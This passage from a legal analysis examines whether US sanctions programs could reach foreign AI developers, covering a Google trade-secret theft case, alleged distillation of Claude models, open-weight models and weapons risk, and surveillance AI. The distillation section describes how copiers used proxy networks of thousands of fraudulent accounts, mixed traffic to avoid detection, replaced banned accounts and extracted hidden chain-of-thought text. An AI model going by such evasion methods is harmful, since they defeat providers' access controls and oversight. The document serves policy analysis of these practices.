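It did sanction an investor, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus. Ding had applied to the firm's start-up programme and had advertised his experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). State says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The other three targets were two MiraclePlus funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions. MiraclePlus is a prominent firm, founded by former Microsoft executive Lu Qi, that has backed some of China's most promising AI and robotics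 start-ups.

State's case against MiraclePlus looks weaker than its case against Zhisuan, even if the investment took place. PAIPA covers significant financial support for a theft, but Ding had finished his uploads by April 2023, and an investor who arrived after that may not have supported the theft. State could answer that the theft continued until the December download, or that MiraclePlus stood to benefit from the stolen files. It wouldn't have to prove that MiraclePlus knew about the files, because the criterion for supporters doesn't mention knowledge. Ding did advertise his familiarity with Google's internal systems when he applied, however, which gave MiraclePlus reason to ask questions.

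OFAC put all five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is for companies subject to particular sanctions chosen from a menu. Although the companies aren't on the SDN List, the sanctions block their property and prohibit all transactions with them except imports of goods. A business that checked only the SDN List would miss them. The sanctions also include the limit on loans from American banks and the ban on American investment.

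At the same time, OFAC issued two general licences, which are standing permissions for anyone who meets their terms. General Licence 1 allows dealings that the cyber program's regulations already permit or exempt. General Licence 2 gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with some of the companies, but it doesn't cover Zhisuan, so Zhisuan's American suppliers got no grace period.

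Zhisuan is the first AI start-up that the government has blocked under PAIPA. The only earlier targets were Operation Zero, its owner and its affiliate. It is unclear whether Zhisuan is the first AI start-up blocked under any program, because OFAC doesn't reliably label AI companies. It filed Operation Zero under "computer programming activities", which would also fit most AI start-ups. OFAC could have listed an AI company years ago for helping a government or an army, without anyone describing it as an AI case.

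China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. A week later it published draft rules on Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe, the rules would let the ministry ban foreign companies that infringe those secrets from trading with China or making new investments there, and bar their staff from the country. The ministry could also act on a potential infringement that posed an "actual threat" to China's interests. It accepted public comments until 24 November.

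### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. Moonshot focused on agents' reasoning and tool use.

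The three developers got access through commercial proxy services, which ran networks of fraudulent accounts and mixed the distillation questions with unrelated traffic to avoid detection. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others took their place within hours. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models.

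These figures come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse. They are also better evidence of how much copying took place than of what it achieved. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improved the copier's model.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, and Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions that month, but none appear to have followed by December 2026. The October sanctions were about files from Google and did not name Moonshot or the other two developers.

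### Are the answers trade secrets?

The developer in the copying case collected millions of answers from an American company's model but took no files. PAIPA would apply only if those answers, or information they reveal, are trade secrets.

A single answer from a model is almost certainly not a trade secret, because the company sent it to a customer who had no duty to keep it confidential and would have sent something similar to anyone else who asked. The company has a better argument that millions of answers together are a trade secret. They reveal a great deal about how the model solves problems, and the company never agreed to sell that knowledge. It prohibited distillation in its terms and may have spent a lot of money trying to detect it.

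A US federal appeals court considered a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife offered the public life insurance quotes from a private database, and its competitors used a bot to copy millions of them. The court held that this could amount to misappropriating the database, even though anyone could look up an individual quote.

But Compulife's competitors had copied part of a database, while a distilled model imitates the original's behaviour without containing its parameters. The copier would also say that it was reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. US trade-secret law treats that as a proper way to discover a secret. The American company could answer that the same law treats misrepresentation as improper, and that the copier lied about who it was. But a developer that opened accounts in its own name and paid its bills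 has a good defense.

Many models work through a problem in text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers extracted these "chain-of-thought processes" too. If a company hides that text from ordinary customers and a copier uses a trick to extract it, the company can more easily claim that it was keeping a secret.

A 2014 statute on economic espionage in cyberspace, which comes just before PAIPA in the U.S. Code, also gives the President blocking powers, and its language is broader. It covers "proprietary information" as well as trade secrets, including source code and data derived from research investments. It also covers obtaining them by fraud or deception, which might fit a case about fake accounts. But the information must still be confidential and not generally known, so applying the statute to answers that a company sells to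 the public raises much the same difficulty as applying PAIPA.

### Do fake accounts make the access unauthorised?

Treasury could avoid most of these problems by using the cyber order. Its theft criterion covers more than trade secrets, but officials would still have to identify intellectual property or confidential information that the copier misappropriated. The access criterion requires only that the copier's access was unauthorised and resulted in a significant threat, regardless of what the copier took.

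The copier would point out that the American company gave each account a password and accepted payment. The copier could cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer took a bribe to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the federal computer-hacking law because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department prohibited such searches. A paying customer who uses a model's answers for a forbidden purpose seems to be in a similar position.

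A customer who uses a false identity is in a weaker position. If the American company refuses customers from the copier's country, the copier was never entitled to an account. If the company has already banned the copier and it returns under another name, it can hardly claim it thought it had permission. Just Security similarly suggests that, in criminal law, hacking charges may fit distillation through fraudulent accounts more directly than trade-secret charges do.

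Treasury also doesn't have to interpret its own order the way courts interpret the criminal statute. OFAC's published examples of malicious activity include getting around a firewall, and using fake accounts to evade a national ban is similar. So using fake accounts would probably make the access unauthorised for the purposes of a designation, particularly after a ban.

### Is breaking the terms of use theft?

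Without the fake accounts, the copying is little more than a breach of contract. The American company can close the developer's accounts and sue, though a lawsuit may achieve little against a defendant with no American assets. PAIPA doesn't define "theft", so the State Department could try to interpret the word broadly enough to cover such a breach. But both times it has used the law, someone had taken confidential material from an employer.

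Even some people who want tougher action seem to doubt that breaking the terms is clearly a crime under existing law. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, testified in May 2025 that Congress should develop "new statutory tools to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service".

Treasury would also have to show a threat to the United States, and its case would depend heavily on who copied the model. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Just Security also argues that a distilled model can lose the original's safeguards while keeping many of its abilities. Officials would have a much weaker case against a Brazilian developer that copied a model to sell a cheaper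 coding assistant. They would have to argue that the copying threatens the US economy because American companies won't spend billions on new models if competitors can copy them cheaply. That concern is plausible for distillation in general, but it is harder to show that one small developer threatens the whole economy.

Copying an American model therefore probably falls outside PAIPA. Treasury could make a reasonable case under the cyber order if the developer used fake accounts on a large scale, but a weak one if the developer only broke the terms of use.

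### Would a new order be better?

A March 2026 Just Security article takes a similar view of existing law. It says the cyber order "might reach" distillation and advises against starting with PAIPA because nobody has settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It recommends a new IEEPA order aimed at the misappropriation of American AI capabilities.

One reason for a new order is that the cyber order covers conduct ranging from ransomware to election interference, while an order about distillation would make clear to Chinese developers exactly what the United States wanted them to stop. The other is that a new order would be more flexible. A designation under the cyber order means blocking, whereas a new order could begin with a narrower measure, such as stopping American cloud companies from selling the developers computing power for AI training. The government could threaten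 harsher sanctions if they carried on, and promise to lift the restrictions if they stopped and dismantled their networks of fake accounts.

The argument about flexibility is stronger. Moonshot presumably understood the warnings it received in July, even without an order that mentioned distillation. But blocking a large Chinese developer would be a drastic first step, and officials may be more willing to impose a milder sanction than to carry out a threat that also alarms their own side.

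The most common objection is that American developers are hypocrites. They trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission and perhaps in breach of websites' terms. After Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk accused the company of stealing training data "at massive scale." Just Security replies that American courts can deal with copyright claims against American companies, that the Chinese developers used thousands of fake accounts, and that the government has its own security interest regardless of how American companies have behaved. This is a fair answer for military uses. It is less convincing if the real purpose of the sanctions is to protect American companies' revenue, since writers and publishers could ask for the same protection against those companies.

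Retaliation is another risk. Beijing could do little to American AI developers, which have few customers in China, but it could restrict exports of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. Just Security recommends escalating in stages partly because of this risk.

Supporters of open-weight models have other reasons for concern. Distillation is a standard research method, and an order that defined it loosely could discourage legitimate use. Sanctions would also affect American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models and rely on the developers for updates or support, though the copies they had already downloaded would keep working.

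## Can the weapons proliferation program reach a developer whose model helps build weapons?

The weapons proliferation program covers a foreign developer that builds a model for a hostile state's nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or that sells services to an institute already listed for such work. It might also cover a developer that publishes a dangerous open-weight model, because officials can act on a risk before harm occurs. They would still have to explain whose weapons the model was likely to advance, and by how much.

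### The order and its criteria

President Clinton declared the underlying emergency in Executive Order 12938 on 14 November 1994, over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the means of delivering them. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Proliferation of Weapons* (2025) extended it for a year beyond 14 November 2025, so it needed another renewal in November 2026. Trump very probably renewed it, because presidents had done so every year since 1994 and Treasury was still adding companies under the program in late September 2026.

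President George W. Bush added blocking sanctions in June 2005. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13382* (2005) names eight targets in its annex: three from North Korea, four from Iran, and Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center, the agency responsible for the country's chemical weapons.

Under the order's main criterion, the Secretary of State can list a foreign person whose activities "materially contributed to, or pose a risk of materially contributing to" the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or of missiles and other systems that deliver them. The order also covers attempts. It doesn't define "materially", but the word must exclude trivial help. It also sets no minimum level of risk, whereas the Balkans order required a "significant" risk.

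Proliferation here includes any effort to make, acquire, develop, move or use the weapons, "by any person or foreign country of proliferation concern". A private group or an individual can therefore count as a proliferator, and the phrase does not require the individual to be foreign. The main criterion does not cover ordinary guns, bombs or artillery, but it does cover missiles that can carry a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon.

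The weapons proliferation program omits two requirements from the cyber order and PAIPA. State doesn't have to show that the particular activity threatens the United States, since the emergency declaration already treats proliferation as a threat. It also doesn't have to show that the company knew what its work was for.

Under the support criterion, Treasury can list anyone who provides "financial, material, technological or other support", or goods or services, either to an activity that meets the main criterion or to a person already blocked under the order. It can also list anyone a blocked person owns or controls, and anyone who acts for a blocked person.

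### How Treasury used the order in 2026

Treasury's 2026 listings under the order mostly targeted Iran's suppliers. The United States and Iran have been at war since February, and Al-Monitor's *US sanctions 10 over allegedly procuring weapons for Iran* (2026) describes the listings as part of a push to isolate Iran economically and make it negotiate. In April, Treasury announced its fifth round of nonproliferation listings since UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, and it announced more rounds in each of the next five months.

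The May round, described in the US Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Networks Supplying Weapons and UAV Components to Iran*, shows how the support criterion can extend the program to conventional weapons. Treasury listed Yushita, a Shanghai trading company, for helping an Iranian agency that had tried to buy shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles from China. Those missiles aren't weapons of mass destruction, but State had listed the agency under the 2005 order in 2012, so Treasury only had to show that Yushita had supported the agency. In the same round, Treasury listed Hitex, a Ningbo company, for supplying or trying to supply carbon fiber and other aerospace materials to an Iranian firm that was already listed.

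Employees can be listed as well. In May Treasury sanctioned Mustad, a Hong Kong company that had handled payments for weapons purchases by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The US Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs* reports that a month later the department added Mustad's director, two other employees and its Shanghai subsidiary. An engineer who worked on a model for a listed customer could also be listed.

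The largest of these rounds came on 24 August, when Treasury listed more than 20 people and companies that had helped Iran's defense ministry obtain equipment for missile development and nuclear research. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, a Hong Kong company called Sweet Ocean had arranged purchases, including laser optics, for Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which is part of the ministry. Treasury listed Sweet Ocean for this support. It also listed Tian Jianbai, who had arranged purchases on Sweet Ocean's behalf, and a Shenzhen company he half owned. Finally, it listed DEC Photonics, a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly sent money to the Shenzhen company. DEC Photonics was four steps away from the university, and those payments are the only specific conduct Treasury alleges against it.

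In September Treasury listed Hong Kong's EC Mojo Technology, which had supplied components to an Iranian buyer. JNS's *US sanctions 10 individuals, entities tied to Iranian military procurement networks* reports that the buyer served Shahid Bakeri Industrial Group, among others. Shahid Bakeri, which makes solid-fueled ballistic missiles, was one of the eight names in Bush's annex, and officials were still using that listing to sanction its suppliers 21 years later.

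None of these listings concerned biological or chemical weapons, and Treasury didn't describe any of the companies as an AI developer. The listings are good evidence of how officials treat suppliers to a known weapons program, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a company with no such customer.

### The satellite image companies

In May, the State Department sanctioned a company over images it had made with AI, but it used a different order, Executive Order 13949, which concerns Iran's conventional arms. According to the department's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it listed three Chinese satellite imagery companies under that order. The order is based on a 1995 emergency over Iran, which the White House renewed separately in March 2026.

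One of the three was Meentropy Technology, better known as MizarVision. It bought commercial satellite images and used machine learning to identify aircraft, fuel stores and radar systems in them, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. It posted the results publicly on Weibo and X. Posts from late February showed F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base and tanker aircraft in Saudi Arabia. American defense intelligence officials reportedly believed that the Revolutionary Guards were using the posts to plan strikes.

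State accused The Earth Eye, another of the companies, of providing images to Iran. It accused MizarVision only of having "published open-source images" of American military activity. Yet it listed both under the same criterion, which covers people who have provided Iran with services or assistance related to the use of arms. State evidently thought a company could assist Iran by publishing something anyone could see.

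This is the best precedent for anyone who wants to sanction the publisher of an open-weight model, but it is a limited one. MizarVision's posts showed where American forces were while those forces were fighting Iran, so they were obviously useful to Iran. A general-purpose model has a vast number of harmless users and may have no military ones. State also had a named beneficiary in Iran, the subject of Executive Order 13949. It couldn't use that order against a developer whose model had helped an unknown amateur in another country.

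MizarVision doesn't seem to have been very troubled. IBTimes UK reports that it put the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement.

### A model built for a state weapons program

The program clearly reaches a foreign developer that a government laboratory hires to train a model for designing chemical weapons. The developer has taken part in an effort to develop the weapons, so State can list it under the main criterion without first listing the laboratory. If the model is unfinished or works badly, State can rely on the risk that it will contribute to weapons development later, or on the developer's attempt to contribute.

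State has used the criterion against weapons research before. In 2014 it listed SPND, an Iranian defense organisation that Treasury describes as primarily responsible for nuclear weapons research, even though Iran had no nuclear weapon.

The order doesn't define "proliferation concern", so State in effect chooses which countries qualify. Iran and North Korea obviously do. A French company that built a model for France's own nuclear arsenal presumably wouldn't be at risk of sanctions, although it would be helping a foreign country develop nuclear weapons.

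The model's purpose might also be unclear. Research on dangerous pathogens can help develop vaccines as well as weapons, and the laboratory would probably claim to be working on vaccines. Officials would look at who paid for the model, what data the developer used to train it and which tasks it was tested on. If the evidence suggested a weapons purpose, the claim about vaccines wouldn't help the developer much. If it didn't, State could still argue that a model with both uses posed a risk when held by a government with a weapons program.

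### A service sold to a listed institute

Here the developer sells an ordinary service to an institute on the SDN List under the 2005 order. Treasury's task is simpler than State's in the previous version because, as under the cyber order, providing any service to a listed customer is enough for sanctions. Treasury doesn't have to show that the model helped anyone build anything. A developer that sold Malek Ashtar University a model for planning experiments would be in much the same position as Sweet Ocean.

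The developer might not know who its customer is. Treasury says the August network used front companies, covert payment channels and logistics firms to hide the Iranian buyers from suppliers. A weapons institute could similarly buy access to a model through a small Hong Kong electronics trader with a clean record. The text would still allow Treasury to list the developer, because this support criterion, like the one in the cyber order, doesn't mention whether the supporter knew whom it was helping.

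Treasury does seem to consider what a target knew when it decides whom to sanction. In the July round, the US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime* called an Italian woman, Dounia Ettaib, "a witting participant" in efforts to buy weapons. Treasury could have listed her without saying this, and officials probably included it because a knowing supplier is a more convincing target than a deceived one. So a developer that checked its customers and closed the trader's account when the truth came out would probably be safe, though it would be relying on Treasury's restraint rather than the wording of the order.

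Treasury may not need the weapons program to sanction a developer with customers in Iran. On 24 August it also issued a sector determination for Iran's technology sector under Executive Order 13902, which lets it sanction a foreign company for operating in that sector or providing services in support of it. An AI developer could therefore be sanctioned for selling to an Iranian software company with no connection to weapons.

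### An open-weight model that anyone can download

The developer in the original weapons case has no customer to check, because it published a model that amateurs later used to make a biological weapon. Could State list the developer, leaving aside whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protects published weights?

State's best argument rests on the word "risk". It could list the publisher under the weapons order before anybody had misused the model, whereas the cyber order requires a break-in or an attempt at one. State could argue that even a small chance of a biological weapon is a serious risk, and that the order doesn't require the chance to be large. It could add that a published model can't be recalled, so waiting for proof would mean waiting for an attack. That is a good reason to have a risk criterion, though a listing wouldn't recall the model either. A listing would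 mainly discourage the developer, and others like it, from publishing the next one.

State could also use a milder measure as a warning. Bush's order added the same criterion to Clinton's order, where it is grounds for measures such as a ban on imports from the company.

The developer's best reply is that State hasn't identified a proliferator. The order covers contributions to an effort by "any person or foreign country of proliferation concern", and there may be no such effort when the developer publishes its model. The argument is stronger if "of proliferation concern" applies to people as well as countries, because an unknown amateur isn't yet of concern to anyone.

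State could answer that someone can create a risk of helping people without knowing who they are. The wording of the 2005 order permits this answer, and a comparison with Executive Order 13949 supports it. Another criterion in the later order also covers a "risk of materially contributing", but only to arms activity by Iran's government or the armed groups it backs. The 2005 order does not specify who must benefit.

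But if any possible future proliferator is enough, the criterion is far too broad, because textbooks, laboratory suppliers and search engines could all help somebody make a weapon. Officials would need a way to distinguish a dangerous model from these, and the order doesn't provide one. In all the 2026 rounds described above, Treasury could identify a particular Iranian body at the end of the chain. State would have a stronger case if it could also identify a específic proliferator, for instance by showing that a group known to want biological weapons had downloaded the model and was asking it how to make them.

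The developer would also stress that it didn't know about the amateurs or want them to succeed. This isn't a defense under the text, but it would matter to officials deciding whether to act, and it would be hard to maintain if the developer had ignored a warning. The developer's own safety tests might be the most damaging evidence, because they could show that it knew its model gave novices real help and released it anyway. Sanctioning developers on the basis of their own tests could discourage testing, since a developer that never tested its model would leave less evidence against itself. State could reduce that problem by also treating a failure to test a powerful model as evidence of risk.

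The government has a stronger case if someone actually makes a weapon with the model, because there is then a proliferator. Treasury could argue that the developer gave "technological" support to the amateurs' work, and under that criterion the developer's contribution doesn't have to be material. The developer would answer that publishing something isn't the same as providing it to a particular person, but State's treatment of MizarVision suggests that officials would reject that argument.

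### What would show that a model helped?

Under the main criterion, the contribution has to be material even when State relies on risk, so a high risk of trivial help isn't enough. State therefore needs some reason to think the model gives people an ability they would otherwise lack.

The best public experiment doesn't provide one. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, versus 6.6% of those without. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

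A developer would rightly cite this result, which suggests that giving a beginner an AI model doesn't turn him into a competent biologist. But so few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out a modest or even fairly large benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

Developers have since reported more worrying results. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded in June that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Although this is a company's assessment of its own model, it is relevant to open-weight models because people who download one can often remove its safeguards. If a foreign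 developer published a model as capable as Mythos 5, State could cite Anthropic's finding as a reason to expect material help for a serious weapons program, though it would have less basis for expecting the same for untrained amateurs.

Evidence from an actual case would be more persuasive than either. Investigators might recover a suspect's conversations with the model and show that it had solved a problem he had been stuck on for months. They would probably have to find those records on his own computer, since the developer of a downloaded model doesn't receive them. They would also want to know whether he could easily have found the same answer elsewhere, because a paragraph he could have copied from a textbook probably wouldn't be a material contribution. But the order doesn't state that a contribution must be indispensable, and a shortcut that saved him a year of work would be material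 on any sensible reading.

State doesn't have to prove any of this to a scientific standard, and it can use classified intelligence. A listing would fit the wording of the order reasonably well if State had good evidence that a particular model could guide a novice through the hardest steps and that the developer knew this when it published the model. On the public evidence, a case against the publisher of an ordinary general-purpose model would be weak until someone had used the model in an attempt to make a weapon.

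## Can the human rights program reach a developer of surveillance AI?

A foreign developer that knowingly sells surveillance AI to an abusive security service fits the human rights program well. Treasury can list anyone who supplies an agency that has committed serious abuses, even if the agency isn't on a sanctions list. But Treasury doesn't appear to have blocked any seller of surveillance technology under this program, and it used the program less in 2025 than in any earlier year.

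### A narrow statute and a broad order

The Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act, which became law in December 2016, extends a 2012 law about Russia to the rest of the world. A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 13818, which implements the Act and declares an emergency under IEEPA over human rights abuse and corruption abroad. The order covers more than the Act does (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

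| | The 2016 Act | Executive Order 13818 |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Extrajudicial killings, torture and other "gross violations" | "Serious human rights abuse" |
| Victims | People who expose officials' crimes, or who seek, exercise or defend human rights | Anyone |
| Link to the abuse | Responsible for it, or an agent of someone in a related matter | Responsible, complicit or engaged in it, even indirectly; attempts count |
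| Corruption | "Significant" corruption by officials and their senior associates | Corruption by current or former officials and people acting for them |
| Supporters | Only those who support corruption | Those who support abuse, corruption, a listed person, or an entity that has engaged in either |
| Leaders | No separate criterion | Leaders and officials of an entity involved in abuse or corruption during their tenure |
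| National emergency | Not required | Required |

The Global Magnitsky Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets the President sanction a company, including an AI developer, that helps a minister embezzle, but not one whose only role is to help police torture people. To sanction the latter, he must use Executive Order 13818, which depends on a declared national emergency.

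Trump's notice in the Federal Register (2025) extended the emergency for a year beyond 20 December 2025. The Federal Register listed another notice on the subject on 3 December 2026, according to a headline and summary accompanying EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026), so Trump has almost certainly renewed the emergency again.

The order, in the Federal Register (2017), doesn't define "serious human rights abuse". OFAC's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2018) left open the possibility of adding definitions later. The Act's term, "gross violations", is clearer because an older foreign aid law defines it. According to the Williams Institute, a research center at UCLA, the definition includes torture and prolonged detention without charges. Officials could treat that definition as a minimum, since any gross violation is presumably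 also a serious abuse.

Treasury could also sanction a surveillance company under the corruption criteria. If a developer bribes an interior minister to win a police contract, Treasury could list it for supporting corruption without showing that the police misused the system.

### The Xinjiang designations

On 9 July 2020, in its best-known use of the order against high-tech repression, Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and four current or former officials, including Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary. The bureau is the police force of Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

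Treasury's announcement described the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, an AI-assisted system that the bureau used to track Uyghurs' movements, contacts and reading, and to decide who might be a threat. Police reportedly sent some of the people the system flagged to detention camps without trial. This is very close to the surveillance case, except that Treasury sanctioned the system's user, not its supplier.

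Human Rights Watch had already traced the platform to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defense company. Treasury later listed more Xinjiang officials under the order, as well as the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs much of the region's economy. It doesn't appear to have used the order to block the platform's supplier or any other technology supplier.

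In December 2021, on the day it listed two more Xinjiang officials, Treasury put the facial recognition company SenseTime under an investment ban instead of blocking it. In May 2022 the Financial Times reported that the Biden administration was moving towards human rights sanctions on the Chinese surveillance camera maker Hikvision, but Treasury doesn't appear to have blocked it.

The legal criteria plainly cover suppliers, so they don't explain this restraint. A more likely explanation is that blocking Hikvision would have caused trouble for customers all over the world, including many with no connection to Xinjiang, whereas a regional police bureau has few American business partners. A small surveillance start-up might therefore be at greater risk than a giant, even if the giant had done more harm.

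### Who gets sanctioned, and who doesn't

Presidents have used the program selectively. In October 2018 leading senators used a provision of the Act to ask Trump who was responsible for the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist, which gave him 120 days to answer. His administration had sanctioned 17 Saudis over the killing, but it declined to make the requested determination, which would have covered Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Senators who wanted action against a surveillance company could make the same kind of request, and the President could again decline.

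The government has since used the program less. The Congressional Research Service counted 70 designations in 2024. The State Department (2026) reports a net increase of three in 2025, to 744 people and organisations under sanctions. REDRESS, a London-based group that works with torture survivors, calls this the lowest annual use on record in its *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions Mid-Year Update* (2026).

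Three of the 2025 listings concerned Brazil. In July Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice overseeing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It accused him of authorising arbitrary detentions and suppressing free speech. In September it added his wife and a family company, and in December it removed all three. *U.S. Global Magnitsky and Related Sanctions* (2026), an update by the advocacy group Human Rights First, calls these sanctions an abuse of the program. The State Department, by contrast, said that in 2025 the program had served an "America First" foreign policy that included "championing free speech".

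An administration can also remove someone from the list for political reasons. In January 2025, the Biden administration sanctioned Antal Rogán, a senior Hungarian minister, for alleged corruption, and the Trump administration removed him within months. Human Rights First's *U.S. Global Magnitsky and Related Sanctions* (2025) calls the removal "dubious".

Even when the victims are obvious, officials may prefer a program other than the human rights one. In November 2025 OFAC listed the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group in Myanmar, partly for facilitating abuses against trafficking victims trapped in scam compounds. Steptoe reports that OFAC used the cyber order when it listed two of the group's leaders a year later.

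The present administration is willing to interpret "serious human rights abuse" broadly, but rarely does. A developer that sold surveillance tools to a government friendly to the United States would probably face little risk of sanctions under this program at the moment. A developer that helped a foreign court identify and punish people for online speech might face more risk, particularly if some of those people were Americans.

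### Orders written with technology in mind

Some country programs describe the surveillance business much more precisely. In April 2012 President Obama signed Executive Order 13606, which deals with information technology that the governments of Iran and Syria use to commit serious human rights abuses. Treasury can list anyone who has operated technology for computer or network disruption, monitoring or tracking that "could assist in or enable" such abuses. It can also list anyone who has supplied either country with goods, services or technology "likely to be used" in this way.

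Under these criteria, Treasury only has to show what the technology was likely to be used for and what it could lead to. It doesn't have to identify a prisoner whom the police used the product to catch, or wait until there is one.

Obama named the first targets in an annex, including Syriatel, a mobile phone company, and Datak Telecom, an Iranian internet provider. In May 2018 Treasury used the order against Hanista Programing Group, an Iranian developer that had distributed altered versions of the messaging app Telegram. According to Treasury, these versions let the Iranian government monitor and track users. Treasury was thus willing to block a software developer over what its product did, at least in a country already under heavy sanctions.

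The Iranian half of the order still appears to be in force, since it is based on the same 1995 emergency as the order used against MizarVision. Trump ended the emergency over Syria in June 2025, so the Syrian half has probably lost its legal basis.

If the developer in the surveillance case had sold its system to Iran, Treasury would have a strong case under this order. The developer could object that searching street camera footage isn't "computer or network" monitoring, a phrase that sounds more like reading emails, but the objection would be weak because its system also searches private messages.

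A newer program on Cuba, created by Executive Order 14404 in May 2026, is aimed at repression there but also allows sector determinations like those for Iran. Diaz Trade Law's *OFAC Extends Cuba Sector Sanctions Risk To Electronics, Manufacturing, Marine, And Technology* (2026) reports that OFAC added the technology sector on 5 November. On the same day, the State Department sanctioned two Chinese electronics companies under the order. A developer working in Cuba's technology sector could now be sanctioned even if it sold booking software to hotels rather than face recognition to the police.

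### Working through the surveillance case

The original case doesn't specify a country. Treasury would probably start with the security service, because the developer hasn't detained anyone. Treasury would need evidence that the service, or some of its members, had committed serious human rights abuse.

Surveillance alone may not count as serious human rights abuse. Many democracies search camera footage and intercept messages, and the United States probably wouldn't want to call all of that serious abuse. How a government treats the people it has watched matters more. Torturing dissidents or holding them for months without charge would almost certainly qualify, but holding them overnight might not. Officials wouldn't have to gather all the evidence themselves, since human rights groups and journalists often document such detentions in detail.

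Treasury would then have to connect the developer to the security service, and the order makes this easy. Like the cyber and weapons orders, it covers support for the prohibited activity or for a listed person. But it also covers goods or services provided to "any entity, including any government entity", that has engaged in serious abuse or "whose members have engaged in" it. So Treasury doesn't have to show that the product played any part in the abuse, or list the security service first.

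On a literal reading, selling a general-purpose model is therefore enough for a developer to be listed. If officers at a police ministry have tortured prisoners, Treasury could list a developer that sold the ministry a chatbot for drafting letters. It could also list a company that sold the ministry office furniture. Officers in many police forces, including those of US allies, have tortured people, so officials can't be applying the criterion to its full extent. They would need some other reason to single out the developer.

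A system that picks out dissidents could connect its developer to the abuse, because it helps the police choose their victims. That connection is much closer than a chatbot's. It would be closer still if the developer had adapted the system for the police, for instance by adding a search for people who had attended a particular protest, or if its engineers worked alongside them. Treasury could then rely on support for the abuse itself and wouldn't need the looser criterion.

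Here too, Treasury can list a supporter that knew nothing about the abuse. To call the developer complicit, though, Treasury would want evidence that it knew about the abuse, and this developer has a good idea of why its customer wants the system. The developer might say it expected the police to look for murderers. That would be believable if the contract limited the system to serious crimes and the developer cut off access when it learned of the detentions, but much less so if the developer renewed the contract after reading newspaper reports about them.

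The case is even easier if the customer is already listed, because Treasury wouldn't have to prove any abuse. A developer that sells to the Xinjiang police today also couldn't plausibly claim ignorance, since the listing has been public since 2020. The developer might even break the law before it is sanctioned, because the order prohibits transactions that cause a violation. If it served the Xinjiang police from rented American servers, it could cause its cloud provider to commit one.

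Once Treasury had blocked the developer, it could sanction the executives who were in charge when the sale took place. The main criteria apply only to foreign persons, but the support criteria apply to "any person", so on paper Treasury could sanction even an American company for supplying a foreign police force.

The order's wording easily covers the developer, and a designation would be a reasonable use of the order. The developer's best protection is that Treasury has apparently never blocked a similar company under this program.

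### Is a future catastrophe a human rights abuse?

The loss-of-control case is much harder to fit into the program because the developer may be exposing millions of people to danger but hasn't yet harmed any of them. The order applies to people who are responsible for serious abuse, complicit in it or engaged in it, all of which require that abuse has taken place. It also covers attempts, but a developer that is trying to keep its system under control isn't attempting to abuse anyone. The weapons and Balkans orders mention risk, and Executive Order 13606 mentions what a technology "could" enable, but the human rights order mentions neither.

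"Abuse" is also an odd word for an accident, because it suggests that someone with power over others has mistreated them, as a jailer or secret policeman might. Few people would call a dam failure a human rights abuse, even if the engineers had been careless.

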